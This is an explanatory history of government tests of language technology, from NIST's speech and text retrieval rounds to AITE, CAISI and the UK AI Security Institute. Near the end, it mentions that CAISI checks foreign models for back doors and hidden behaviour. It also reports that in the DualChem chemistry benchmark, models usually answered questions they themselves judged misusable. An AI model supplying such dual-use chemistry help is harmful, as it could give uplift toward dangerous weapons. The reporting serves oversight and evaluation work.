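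This kind of analysis often comes late or not at all, because the workshop is held so soon after the test. Odyssey 2026 (2026), a speaker recognition conference, held a special session on the 2024 data because the workshop in December 2024 had only preliminary results. Its organisers hoped for papers that went beyond "tweaking parameters".

### Comparing one round with another

If NIST changes the test and the error rate rises, the systems may have got worse or the test may have got harder. In 2005 a couple of laboratories separated the two effects by running their unchanged 2004 systems on the new recordings. Przybocki and colleagues show the results for one of these systems, which did slightly better on the 2005 recordings than on the 2004 ones. The new test was therefore probably a little easier, but that difference accounted for only a small part of the year's improvement.

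Another method is to keep a "progress" set, test material that systems process again in a later round. NIST did this in its 2014 keyword search tests, which used the previous year's test language as well as a new one. A team that does better on the old material has improved at that task, even if the new language is much harder. The comparison is fair only if developers do not use the old material to develop their systems between rounds.

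Keeping the tests new was difficult in speaker recognition because data from each round was later used for training. From about 2006, teams trained whole systems on hundreds of hours of speech from earlier rounds. For the 2012 round, NIST released all the earlier speech from known speakers so that teams could use it to model those speakers' voices. That round differed so much from the others that the Brno researchers left it out of their long-term comparison.

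NIST also tried giving teams repeated scores within a round. In 2014 it ran a challenge with a live leaderboard, which scored each entry on just over 40% of the test data. The 2019 telephone challenge received 1,347 submissions from 67 organisations, according to NIST, an average of about 20 each. All entries can be compared on such a leaderboard, but only the test data it leaves out stays blind.

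The most thorough comparison came from outside NIST. Matějka and colleagues took five recognition methods, from the standard one of the 1990s to a neural network of 2018, and ran them on tests from 2004 to 2018. For each test, they trained the systems only on data available at the time. Newer methods generally had lower error rates. On the 2006 test, the neural network alone beat the combination of eleven systems that Brno and its partners had entered that year.

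This resembles the experiment that could show whether DARPA's tests delayed neural networks in speech recognition. In speaker recognition, at least, a shortage of data was not the obstacle by 2006. The network did poorly on the 2004 test, probably because it had too little training data. But the researchers restricted only the data and used modern training methods and computers, so the result does not show that a laboratory could have built the network in 2006.

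They also trained all five methods on YouTube interviews with celebrities, unconnected with any NIST test, and found that error rates mostly rose from the earlier tests to the later ones. This suggests that NIST's tests were getting harder while the methods improved, although the tests up to 2010 were about equally hard for the neural network. The evidence is imperfect because a system trained on celebrity interviews may do worse on telephone calls in Tunisian Arabic than one trained on similar calls.

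Outside researchers can repeat such work only once they have the recordings, which can take years. Greenberg, Martin and colleagues (2026) published the *2012 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Test Set* through LDC 14 years after the test. The *Challenge Description* for the TidyVoice Challenge, a rival competition, criticises NIST's data for being proprietary and covering too few languages.

### What participants may say about their results

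In DARPA's tests of read speech, NIST had printed laboratories' names beside their error rates, but the speaker recognition community preferred not to name winners and losers in open meetings and publications. According to Przybocki and colleagues, the aim was to let laboratories enter risky methods without fear of public embarrassment.

Under the 2024 rules, a team may publish its own results, but it needs written consent before publicly comparing them with those of another named team. It may not mention its ranking in advertisements, even if it came first, or claim that NIST endorses its system. A federal regulation also forbids companies to use NIST's test results in advertising to suggest that NIST approves of a product. NIST's summary charts leave out team names, and a team may identify only its own result.

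NIST excludes teams from future rounds if they break the rules or do not send someone to the workshop to explain how their system works. Teams must therefore share their methods, even though they may not advertise their rankings.

These rules probably make it easier for companies to take part, but they have not stopped researchers from copying the top-scoring systems. Matějka and colleagues describe a method for removing the effects of telephones that worked very well in the 2004 round. Hardly anyone noticed it, because it was not part of a top-scoring system. It became standard after a leading entry used it two years later.

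Gonzalez-Rodriguez had similar complaints in 2014. Many entries differed only in small details, and teams bet on "winning horses" because new approaches started out behind, a problem Bourlard had also complained about in speech recognition. Laboratories also formed large consortia and combined their systems, sometimes tens of them, which improved their ranking but produced combinations nobody would use. The 2014 leaderboard probably made teams compete harder, since it showed every participant the others' names and best scores. By 2024, according to Greenberg and colleagues, single systems were competitive with combined ones, so there may now be less reason to build such large combinations.

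The rules also limit what buyers can learn. A bank that wants to verify callers by voice can see from NIST's charts how well the best systems performed, but not who made them. It has to ask each vendor for its results, and a vendor that did poorly can decline.

### Babel's surprise languages

IARPA wanted software that could find words in recordings of almost any language. Existing recognisers had often taken years to develop, mostly for English, and did much worse in other languages. But an intelligence agency may suddenly need to search recordings in a language for which nobody has built a recogniser. IARPA's stated aim for Babel was to be able to build a transcription system for any new language within a week, accurate enough for keyword searches.

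Four teams began work in 2012. IBM led one and BBN led another, and the other two came from Carnegie Mellon and the Berkeley institute where Nelson Morgan had worked on neural networks. IARPA's *Babel Overview* (2011) sets out the plan for the first two periods.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 15 months | 12 months |
| Languages for development | 4 | 5 |
| Share of the training speech with transcripts | 100% | At most 75% |
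| Recordings | Telephone only | Telephone and other microphones |
| Final test | Development languages and a surprise language | Development languages and a surprise language |

The teams spent the first period on Cantonese, Pashto, Tagalog and Turkish. The surprise language was Vietnamese, and Mary Harper, who managed the programme, reports in *The Babel Program and Low Resource Speech Technology* that they had four weeks to build a system for it. The eventual aim was one week, and IARPA's *Babel Kickoff Summary* says the time and the amount of transcribed speech were to shrink in each period.

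For each language, IARPA supplied 40 to 80 hours of transcribed natural conversation, recorded over various microphones and telephone networks. This was far less than the 2,000 hours available for English telephone calls in 2004, but still substantial for a language that few companies served.

IARPA judged the systems by how well they found keywords, not by word error rate. Its measure, the actual term-weighted value, gives credit for correct hits and subtracts penalties for misses and false alarms. IARPA set the weights, which raised the same problem of choosing them as in speaker recognition. The program calculates a value for each keyword and averages them. Suppose one keyword occurs 100 times in the recordings and another, the name of a village, occurs once. Missing one occurrence of the common word loses 1% of its hits, while missing the village loses all of them. Word error rate would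 count the two misses equally, even though missing the village matters more to an analyst looking for it.

NIST ran the tests and opened the Vietnamese one to teams outside the programme. The team with the highest official score on Vietnamese merged the hits from several recognisers and adjusted the hits' confidence scores to make them comparable across keywords. Across five languages, such techniques sometimes raised the keyword score by 8 to 10 points out of 100. They improved the search without necessarily improving the transcript. But running several recognisers takes more work and computation, which may be impractical for an analyst in a hurry.

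NIST held further rounds each year until 2016. For the last one, it planned to reveal the language on 20 July (Huang, 2016, *NIST Open Keyword Search 2016 Evaluation*). Only the teams led by BBN and IBM were still in the programme by then. The language was Georgian, and BBN's team had the highest score.

### Did surprise measure general ability?

With a fixed test language, a team can spend years on pronunciation rules, word lists and settings that are useless for any other language. The score then measures how good the finished system is, whereas a surprise language tests how quickly the team can build a new one. IARPA wanted to buy that ability, so the surprise test came closer to the real task, and it removed one cause of Godfrey's gap. The failure of Brno's neural-network inputs in 2016 also shows that a method can look good for years and then fail when the language changes.

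The surprise was limited, though. Teams knew that they would get telephone conversations, roughly how much of the speech would have transcripts, and how NIST would score the results. They could also rehearse on the development languages. This was reasonable, because the point of the programme was to learn to build systems quickly. But a good score on Vietnamese is weak evidence of how the same methods would handle news broadcasts or a language with no transcripts. The score also depends on the team's resources, since a large laboratory can put more people and computers to work during those four weeks than a small one.

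One new language per round is a very small sample. If a team scores higher on its second surprise language than on its first, its methods may have improved or the language may be easier. Even within a round, a team might win because its methods suit a language with tones, or because one of its members speaks it. Testing thousands of keywords would make the score for Vietnamese more precise, but Vietnamese would still be no more typical of the world's languages. Reusing the previous test language helped NIST measure progress, but by then that language was no longer a surprise. Testing each team on three or four unrelated languages in each round would have given much better evidence of general ability.

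It would also have cost a lot more. IBM's careful transcribers needed 12 to 14 hours for each hour of English telephone speech. At that pace, transcribing 40 to 80 hours of training speech would take roughly 500 to 1,100 hours of work for each language, not counting the test recordings or finding speakers. Faster transcribers would have lowered the cost, but the organisers also had to keep the language secret while many people worked on it, and they could use each language as a surprise only once.

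The recordings remained useful after the tests. NIST offered data from 24 Babel languages to participants in the 2016 round, and LDC later sold the language packs for $25 each. A sponsor that pays for a new test every year therefore also builds up training data, which is most valuable for languages that have little of it.

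## NIST and the Linguistic Data Consortium: who built and paid for the tests

Babel divided the work much as DARPA's own programmes did. The sponsor set the goals and paid, NIST designed and scored the tests, and universities and companies competed to build the best system. From 1992, a separate organisation, the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) at the University of Pennsylvania, also supplied DARPA's programmes with recordings and texts.

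A contractor that wrote or scored its own test could cheat, and the abstract of a conference talk says the common task method began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud" (AAAS, 2011). Honest contractors could also spoil a test, for instance by choosing their own grammars, as in 1976, or by taking a test whose sentences they had written, as BBN did in 1987.

People who prepare data can also favour a team without meaning to. Annotators sometimes save time by correcting a program's output. If one of the competitors built that program, some of its mistakes may remain in the reference answers, and the scoring will count them as correct. Cieri and colleagues, who work at LDC, say that annotators had to use this shortcut carefully, if at all. LDC also had to keep the data it made for a programme on tracking news topics separate from its own research on the same subject.

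DARPA's programme managers also had a stake in the scores, because they had to justify their budgets. NIST had less to gain from a flattering result, but its sponsors made many of the important decisions. ARPA's manager dropped the double penalty for wrong answers from the air travel tests, and DARPA set the pass marks for GALE. NIST was therefore more independent in scoring the tests than in deciding what to test or how heavily to penalise each error.

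The people who made the data could affect the results too. In GALE, whether a team passed could depend on which editors corrected its translations.

### The Linguistic Data Consortium

By the early 1990s researchers were short of data. Mark Liberman and John Godfrey wrote in 1993 that even the largest companies could not easily afford enough, and that universities and smaller companies might have to drop out of the research almost entirely. Laboratories that had made corpora often kept them to themselves or shared them on inconsistent terms.

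DARPA invited proposals for an organisation to collect and distribute such material, and chose the University of Pennsylvania as its host. The grant that started LDC in 1992 required it to become self-supporting through membership and licence fees. The National Science Foundation and NIST also helped pay for its first years.

LDC's members pay an annual fee and keep access to every corpus released during their membership years. Nonmembers can license many of the corpora individually. The standard fee has risen only once, in 2005, while inflation roughly halved the value of a dollar between 1992 and 2021. In real terms, a standard membership in 2021 cost 63% of its original price.

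Over the same period LDC released more corpora, averaging 18 a year in its first eight years and 36 a year from 2004. By 2022 its catalogue had more than 900, in 107 languages and dialects. The number of corpora is only a rough measure of output, because one corpus may contain far more material or need far more annotation than another.

At first LDC distributed other people's corpora and helped pay for new ones. By 1995 DARPA's programmes needed more data than the existing suppliers could provide, so LDC began collecting its own, starting with telephone conversations for a programme with an approaching deadline. It later recorded news broadcasts, transcribed speech and compiled pronunciation dictionaries. It also built a satellite link to the Voice of America's network to collect news in many languages.

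LDC added the data it collected to its catalogue, so researchers outside a DARPA programme could later use recordings made for it. Fees kept the catalogue going between programmes, but LDC still depended on the government, whose programmes paid for much of the new data.

A programme with a fixed data budget also had to divide it between training and test data. NIST wanted test sets large and varied enough to give statistically significant results, but spending more on them left less for training data. Sponsors often also wanted the data to become more realistic each year.

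Besides supplying data, LDC organised DIHARD, a series of tests in which systems had to work out who was speaking when. LDC chose and annotated the recordings, helped decide on the metrics and sometimes ran the scoring. Cieri and colleagues say that running tests on this scale takes skills that NIST has in abundance and many research groups lack, and that they welcomed NIST's interest in the latest rounds.

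### Text retrieval copies the speech tests

In 1989 officials from several US agencies began planning TIPSTER, a programme on searching large collections of text and extracting facts from them. Prange recalls in *Evaluation Driven Research* that he and other planners "looked with envy" at DARPA's speech programme. They attributed its success to regular testing and decided to copy that approach. Charles Wayne, who ran TIPSTER for DARPA, asked Donna Harman of NIST to build the test material.

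To test a search system, researchers need a set of documents, a set of topics to search for, and a list of the documents relevant to each topic. They usually calculate recall, the share of all relevant documents that the system found, and precision, the share of the documents it returned that are relevant. If 250 documents are relevant and a system returns 200, of which 100 are relevant, its recall is 40% and its precision is 50%.

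Before TIPSTER, the largest collection in common use had about 12,000 documents. Harman's collection had about 750,000, according to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010). Companies had been reluctant to adopt researchers' search methods because nobody had shown that they worked on collections of a realistic size.

There were too many documents to check each one against every topic. Soboroff, Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Multimedia and Language Tasks*, calculate that checking a later collection of 733 million web pages at 30 seconds a page would take almost 700 years per topic. NIST instead used pooling, a method British researchers had proposed in the 1970s. Assessors read only the 100 documents that each system ranked highest, and everything outside this pool counted as irrelevant.

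Pooling works badly if all the systems search the same way, because they miss the same documents. This was one reason NIST proposed opening the tests to teams from anywhere in the world, not just DARPA's contractors. DARPA agreed, and NIST held the first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) in 1992. The outside teams were useful to NIST even if they did badly, because their results helped build the answer key.

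In the first round, teams submitted 33 sets of results, which could have put at most 3,300 different documents into the pool for a topic. The pool actually held more than a third of that number. Harman, in *Overview of TREC-1*, took this variety as support for pooling, because a varied pool should include more of the relevant documents. But it could also mean that a 34th system would have found relevant documents that no assessor had read. Anyone who later tries an unusual method on an old collection therefore risks having some of the relevant documents it finds counted as errors.

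The planners had badly underestimated how long the data would take to prepare. Prange says the job was several orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones, and that a few government researchers finished it only through "sometimes even heroic efforts". The contractors had to begin their research before the data was complete. Harman reports in *Document Detection Overview* that the contractors could attempt only half of one of the two tasks in their first test, because the documents were late and they had few examples of relevant ones to train on.

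TIPSTER's contractors and TREC's volunteers worked on the same collection, but the contractors had an extra round of testing. They could also submit as many sets of results as they liked, while volunteers could submit only two for each task. A company that wanted to protect its methods could enter for scoring only.

Liberman has said that many groups would join a common task without being paid, giving the example of four funded teams and forty participants. Rowe and colleagues' figures for TREC can be used to check this.

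| Year | Organisations taking part in TREC |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 25 |
| 1994 | 33 |
| 1996 | 38 |
| 1997 | 51 |
| 2000 | 69 |
| 2005 | 117 |
| 2008 | 56 |

Forty participants is about right for 1996, but too high for the first round and far too low for 2005. Four funded teams is plausible for the mid-1990s, since TIPSTER then had seven contractors and some of them worked on extracting facts. Over the years, about half of the participants were universities and about a third were companies.

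TREC also relied on defence money. DARPA paid for the time Harman and her colleagues spent on the first collection. More than a decade later, DARPA and another Defense Department research office were still co-sponsors, according to Voorhees's *Overview of TREC 2004*.

### What TREC was worth

In 2008 NIST hired RTI International, a research institute, to work out whether TREC had been worth the money. Rowe and colleagues, who did the study, surveyed people who worked on search technology and based their estimates on 93 respondents in the United States, 61 of them at universities and 28 at companies.

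They asked these people how much money TREC's data, methods and workshops were worth to them, a technique economists call contingent valuation. They then scaled up the answers to cover organisations that had not responded. Because a dollar in 1991 could have earned a return elsewhere, they discounted later costs and benefits by 7% a year.

| | Respondents only | Scaled up |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits, 1991–2009 | $105 million | $153 million |
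| Benefits after discounting | $53.3 million | $80.7 million |
| Costs after discounting | $15.9 million | $15.9 million |
| Benefit per dollar of cost | $3.35 | $5.07 |

NIST has often quoted the result. One NIST speech rounds it to $3 to $5 for every dollar.

The cost estimate is fairly reliable. NIST and its partners spent about $29 million over 19 years, or $1.5 million a year, in 2009 dollars. The benefits are much less certain, because few people can say how much a free data set saved them a decade earlier. Most respondents had used TREC's data and 83% had attended its workshops, so they had reason to want the programme to continue. The study also compared TREC with a scenario in which no public agency supported anything like it. If another organisation would have built a large collection a few years later, the true benefit was smaller.

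Even so, TREC would have lost money only if the respondents had overstated its benefits more than threefold. The calculation also leaves out the benefits to people who use search engines. Respondents credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009, but this is little more than a guess. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told Rowe and colleagues that TREC had mattered less to web search since the early 2000s, because its collections had not kept up with the ones search companies used.

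The evidence for the early years is more direct. Three researchers ran each year's version of their search system on the original 1992 collection and found that its results had improved by 20 to 25% a year up to 1997. Because the collection stayed the same, an easier test could not explain the improvement. But the researchers knew the collection well by then, and nobody can say how much they would have achieved without TREC.

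### The end of the large speech-to-text rounds

NIST's speech transcription tests later lost influence to companies in much the same way. The Rich Transcription series began in 2002 with English news broadcasts, telephone conversations and meetings, and by 2004 it also covered Mandarin and Arabic. The last round that NIST lists, in 2009, used only English meetings.

One reason was that companies no longer depended on the government for data. In 1993 the largest companies had struggled to afford enough. By 2016 Microsoft was having far more speech transcribed every week than NIST's best-known telephone test contained. Companies that sold voice products could also record their own customers, which gave them material closer to real use than paid conversations between strangers. In 2017 Kenneth Church pointed to the growth of consumer markets, which had become much larger than public funding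 for speech.

The companies' lead in data cannot be the whole explanation, because the telephone rounds stopped in 2004, well before most people talked to their phones. DARPA began GALE the following year and made translation its main goal. The change in DARPA's goals therefore probably mattered more at first, and the companies' lead later gave the government less reason to restart the rounds.

NIST returned to transcription in 2020 and 2021 with its OpenASR challenges, which covered languages with little training data. Companies had less reason to collect their own recordings in these languages.

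### France's measurement laboratory

France's Laboratoire National de Métrologie et d'Essais (LNE), a national laboratory for measurement and testing, is similar to NIST. Messina, Avrin and Ribeiro describe the two laboratories' work in a chapter for the OECD. LNE did more work in language technology as NIST's large transcription rounds ended. It tested question answering and machine translation in the QUAERO programme between 2008 and 2014, and chatbots that discussed recipes from 2020 to 2022. The chatbots succeeded about 60% of the time when they had a definite task, but less than 30% in open conversation.

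LNE also had the usual trouble scoring translations. Its systems scored only about 35% when only one translation counted as correct, and more than 70% when people judged the output.

Messina and colleagues compared eight test programmes run by NIST and LNE with 36 AI benchmarks, mostly by rating them on a list of qualities. The laboratories' tests were closer to real use, but harder to reproduce and less likely to have automatic scoring. Messina and colleagues attribute this to sponsors, who often pay for a single test that suits their own application. All three authors had worked for NIST or LNE, so the high rating for realism deserves some caution, but they had no such reason to give their own tests low ratings for consistency.

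They also say that companies usually pay for tests only once a technology works reasonably well and might make money. LNE's dependence on sponsors could therefore leave the same kind of gap as NIST's, with an important task left untested because nobody wants to pay for the test.

LDC's European counterpart is the European Language Resources Association (ELRA). Like LDC, it took on more kinds of work over its first 20 years.

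### Why some of the tests lasted

NIST's staff often stayed with the same tests for years. David Pallett worked on the speech tests for almost a decade, and the group that runs TREC has been testing search systems since 1989. People who had run earlier rounds could remember what had gone wrong, but the Switchboard test of 2000 still included speakers from the training data.

NIST also took care in choosing and training the people who labelled its data. It hired former intelligence analysts to judge many of TREC's search results, and trained its own annotators to describe videos. Their descriptions averaged 19 words, compared with 7 and 9 in two well-known collections written by casual online workers. Soboroff and colleagues found that many of the short descriptions were generic or identical, though longer ones are not always better. They say that paying for training saved them time cleaning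 up the data.

TREC's organisers ended both of the original tasks by 2000 and moved on to web pages, video, genetics papers and legal documents. Some of this data was hard to get. Privacy law made it almost impossible to share real email for a test of spam filters, for example, so the organisers used messages that had become public during the investigation of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. The video tests became a separate series, TRECVID, which attracted an average of 75 teams a year.

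Having several sponsors also helped TIPSTER. Prange doubted that any agency could have started it and kept it going alone. In early 1992 another government programme added more than $5 million, which paid for much of the data preparation.

Participants kept coming because they benefited. Three-quarters of the American researchers in Rowe and colleagues' survey had published papers using TREC's data, and 84% of the academics thought that taking part as a student helped people find jobs. IBM wrote, in a passage NIST quotes in its slides, that what it learned at TREC had improved its products. These views come from people who had stayed involved, and a company that left because it gained nothing would probably have answered differently.

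NIST still had experienced staff and good procedures when its large transcription rounds ended, so these were not enough to keep a test going. TREC had the advantage that it could move to new kinds of search whenever companies overtook it on an old one. A laboratory that wanted to work on spam or legal documents still needed TREC's data, and often could not have made it alone. By the 2010s, the companies with the best English speech recognisers no longer needed NIST's recordings and could report their own error rates without a government test.

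## Government tests of today's AI: AITE, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, test their own models and publish the scores. Governments have two reasons to test them too. Researchers and buyers want scores from someone who isn't selling the model, on questions it wasn't trained on. Security officials want to know whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon.

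NIST started the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026 for researchers and buyers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is also part of NIST, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deal with security. Their access to a model depends on how its developer distributes it. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but a closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders can only send it requests.

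| | AITE | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | Data owners propose them and NIST selects | CAISI and other US agencies | UK AISI |
| Who sees the test data | The owner and NIST | Anyone, for public tests; only the testers and their partners, for private ones | The same |
| Who must take part | Nobody | Nobody, but CAISI can test open-weight models without asking | UK AISI can test open-weight models without asking, but needs developers' help to remove closed models' safeguards |
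| What the public gets | Named models' scores, with uncertainty | Assessments of Chinese models, and guidance on testing | Scores for named American and Chinese models |
| Who pays | NIST runs the tests and owners supply the data | US government, $10 million a year | British government, roughly $80 million a year |

### AITE: blind data from outside owners

In AITE's road map, NIST (2026) gives three aims: to host tests as a neutral third party, to use unreleased data, and to measure how well the best models perform many different tasks. Using unreleased data guards against contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data. Developers train models on much of the internet, so if someone has posted a test there with its answers, a high score may show only that the model has memorised them.

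AITE has two kinds of participant. A data provider gives NIST a data set that nobody else can obtain and a task to perform on it, and learns how well leading models do that task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. Anyone who accepts the rules can join.

In AITE, developers send their models to NIST instead of receiving the test data, as they did in the speech tests. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the agency will protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for government material that is not secret but that officials may not share freely. If the questions never leave NIST, it can give next year's models the same test and compare them directly with this year's. But a developer that kept its model on its own computers and let NIST query it remotely would receive every question.

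The first three tasks use vision language models, which take in images as well as text. One concerns quantum dots, specks of semiconductor small enough to trap single electrons. Another uses genomics data, and the third involves finding events in video for public safety.

DARPA chose its speech tasks to get a particular technology, whereas AITE's tasks depend on who offers suitable data. In the early phases, NIST will choose among the offers by how easy each test would be to add and how much difference it expects the test to make. This is a practical way to start, but it favours owners with tidy data sets, so the early leaderboard may be more useful to a physics laboratory than to an office that wants a model to answer letters.

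NIST plans four phases. It will accept very few new tests and models in the first, a small number in the second and a large number in the third, and the program will keep growing in the fourth. It has set no dates because the timing depends on its capacity and on how many people take part. Eventually it wants hundreds of automated tests, some using sensitive data from government operations.

AITE began with results from only one model, so they couldn't be used to compare models. NIST scheduled AITE's evaluation period to start in August 2026, and by early December its news page had no announcement of further results. When more results are added, the public leaderboard will name each model and give its score on each task with a measure of uncertainty. Buyers will be able to learn more from it than from NIST's speaker recognition charts, which leave out the teams' names.

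### How far three tasks can generalise

The uncertainty reported with a score covers only part of what a reader wants to know. Suppose a model labels 400 images in one task and gets 80% right.

standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400) = 0.02

The 95% range is about two standard errors either way, or 76 to 84%. It estimates how well the model would do on more images of the same kind from the same source. Another laboratory's images might be much harder.

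Estimating how the model would do on a new task requires knowing how much its scores vary between tasks. Suppose it scores 80%, 65% and 50% on the three tasks. The average is 65% and the standard deviation is 15 percentage points, so the standard error of the average is 15 ÷ √3, or 8.7 points. With only three tasks, the 95% range extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average, from 28% to 102%. The three scores are therefore almost useless for estimating the model's average over all tasks. With 100 tasks and the same spread, the range would be 62% to 68%.

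Even that calculation assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the ones people care about, which volunteered data sets are not. NIST itself warns readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks. It says some generalisation might become possible in some circumstances once AITE has many more data sets and tasks.

An organisation that needs to know how a model will perform in its own work therefore has to test it there. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft guide to designing such tests. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The guide's four-stage method starts from what the organisation wants to find out and results in a set of "Events", like those of a decathlon, which produce data on the qualities the organisation cares about. NIST published the draft on 7 August and took comments until 6 October.

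The draft and AITE make opposite trade-offs. If every hospital designs its own test of note-taking software, each learns more about its own wards than it could from any leaderboard, but the hospitals can't easily compare their results. Messina and colleagues found much the same trade-off in the tests that NIST and its French counterpart ran for sponsors.

### CAISI's remit and agreements

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the government's testing guidelines. The Trump administration kept the unit but renamed it twice. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that matches the president's new official term for AI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).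 Most of its published work carries the older name, CAISI.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's current duties. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It compares American systems with those of adversaries and checks the adversaries' systems for back doors and other hidden behaviour. It also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and helps NIST's staff to secure US "dominance" of international standards.

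These last duties fit awkwardly with testing. NIST's speech testers did not have to promote the laboratories they scored, but CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones while also working to help the American industry succeed. This does not make its scores wrong, but it gives outsiders more reason to want to see its methods, so that they can check results that are unfavourable to Chinese models.

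CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, on evaluating AI before the government acquires it. Another agreement, with the non-profit OpenMined, is for research.

CAISI is small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

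### A chemistry test with a private partner

CAISI has so little money that it relies partly on companies to build its tests. Under an agreement announced in February 2025, it works with Scale AI, which makes tests for governments and businesses. Their first joint benchmark, DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry and Scale supplied most of the expertise in building tests.

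DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and carrying out syntheses. Experts compiled the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. The questions are about processes that could make either something useful or something dangerous, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests. The developers wanted to measure "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

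Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. They generally got about 50% right, and the best got roughly 67%. A lower word error rate is better, but a higher score on these questions isn't obviously better. A chemist would want a model to answer more of them correctly, while an official worried about poison gas might prefer that it got some wrong or refused to answer.

Scale therefore also looked at refusals. Its researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such relationship. The models' assessments of how serious a question was often differed from experts'. Even when a model identified that an answer could be misused, it usually gave it.

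These results are weaker evidence of uplift. A model that answers half of the questions correctly may be no more help than a textbook, or it may supply the step that a novice could not work out. To measure uplift, researchers would have to give people a task and compare those who had the model with those who did not.

Scale kept the questions private because models can overfit to widely circulated tests. This protects against contamination only while Scale and CAISI both keep the questions from developers. The arrangement is safer than having a competitor write the test, as happened with BBN in 1987. But Scale also sells testing services to private companies, so CAISI has to trust it to keep the two kinds of work separate.

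### The executive order of June 2026

Most of CAISI's testing is unclassified. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a separate, classified process for judging how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The order also directs agencies to strengthen the government's own computer systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as the latest in a series of orders on AI and cybersecurity.

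The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers, according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The benchmark had to include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

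The government asks developers that join to give it access to any covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get the model early so they can prepare their defences. A developer can decline. Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*, another law firm's summary, notes that the president expressly ruled out any power to license models or approve them in advance.

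The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework. An official said the agencies had met their deadline and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But the White House did not release the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that it still had not released them five weeks later.

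The agencies have good reasons to keep some of this secret. Publishing test questions about breaking into computers could help attackers, and secret questions can't end up in training data. The case for hiding the general rules is weaker, because a developer deciding whether to join would want to know what the agencies will measure and what happens after a high score.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects to how the order divides the work. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark has a flaw, no outsider has both the access and the expertise to find it. The government has also published no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company it turns down cannot tell why.

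Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not take money from AI developers. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, one of the centres she suggests, competed in DARPA's speech tests in 1991. Liu accepts that another layer of review would take time and money.

The proposal would probably catch technical mistakes, but it offers less protection against pressure from the government. Lincoln Laboratory and the other centres work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be independent of the developers but not fully independent of the agency whose benchmark they were checking.

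### What CAISI stopped publishing

About a week after the order, news outlets reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, attributes this to another outlet, which cited several unnamed people. Official pages show what CAISI published before and after.

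| 2026 | Publication or event |
|---|---|
| April | CAISI evaluates DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model |
| About 10 June | News outlets report the instruction to stop |
| After 16 June | CAISI publishes an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai |
| 23 July | CAISI and UK AISI publish an assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI |
| August | Members of Congress begin asking why the reports have stopped |
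| 28 October | Scale publishes DualChem |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research |
| By 5 December | CAISI issues guidance on testing and on handling incidents |

CAISI published at least two more assessments of Chinese models in the weeks after the reported instruction. If the report is right, the administration may have meant only American models, or it may have allowed exceptions. The headline comparisons in the Kimi K3 assessment are with an average for leading American models rather than with each of them by name. This is consistent with a ban on reports about individual American models, but it does not prove there was one.

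By November the pause seems to have broadened. ABC News carried a statement that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and in late November NIST's page for the unit still listed the GLM-5.2 assessment among its news. DualChem is consistent with this because Scale, rather than CAISI, published it.

Some publication had resumed by early December. NIST was taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, and had issued practices for preparing for and responding to incidents while developers train and evaluate models. Both are useful guidance for people who test models, but neither gives the public results for any particular model.

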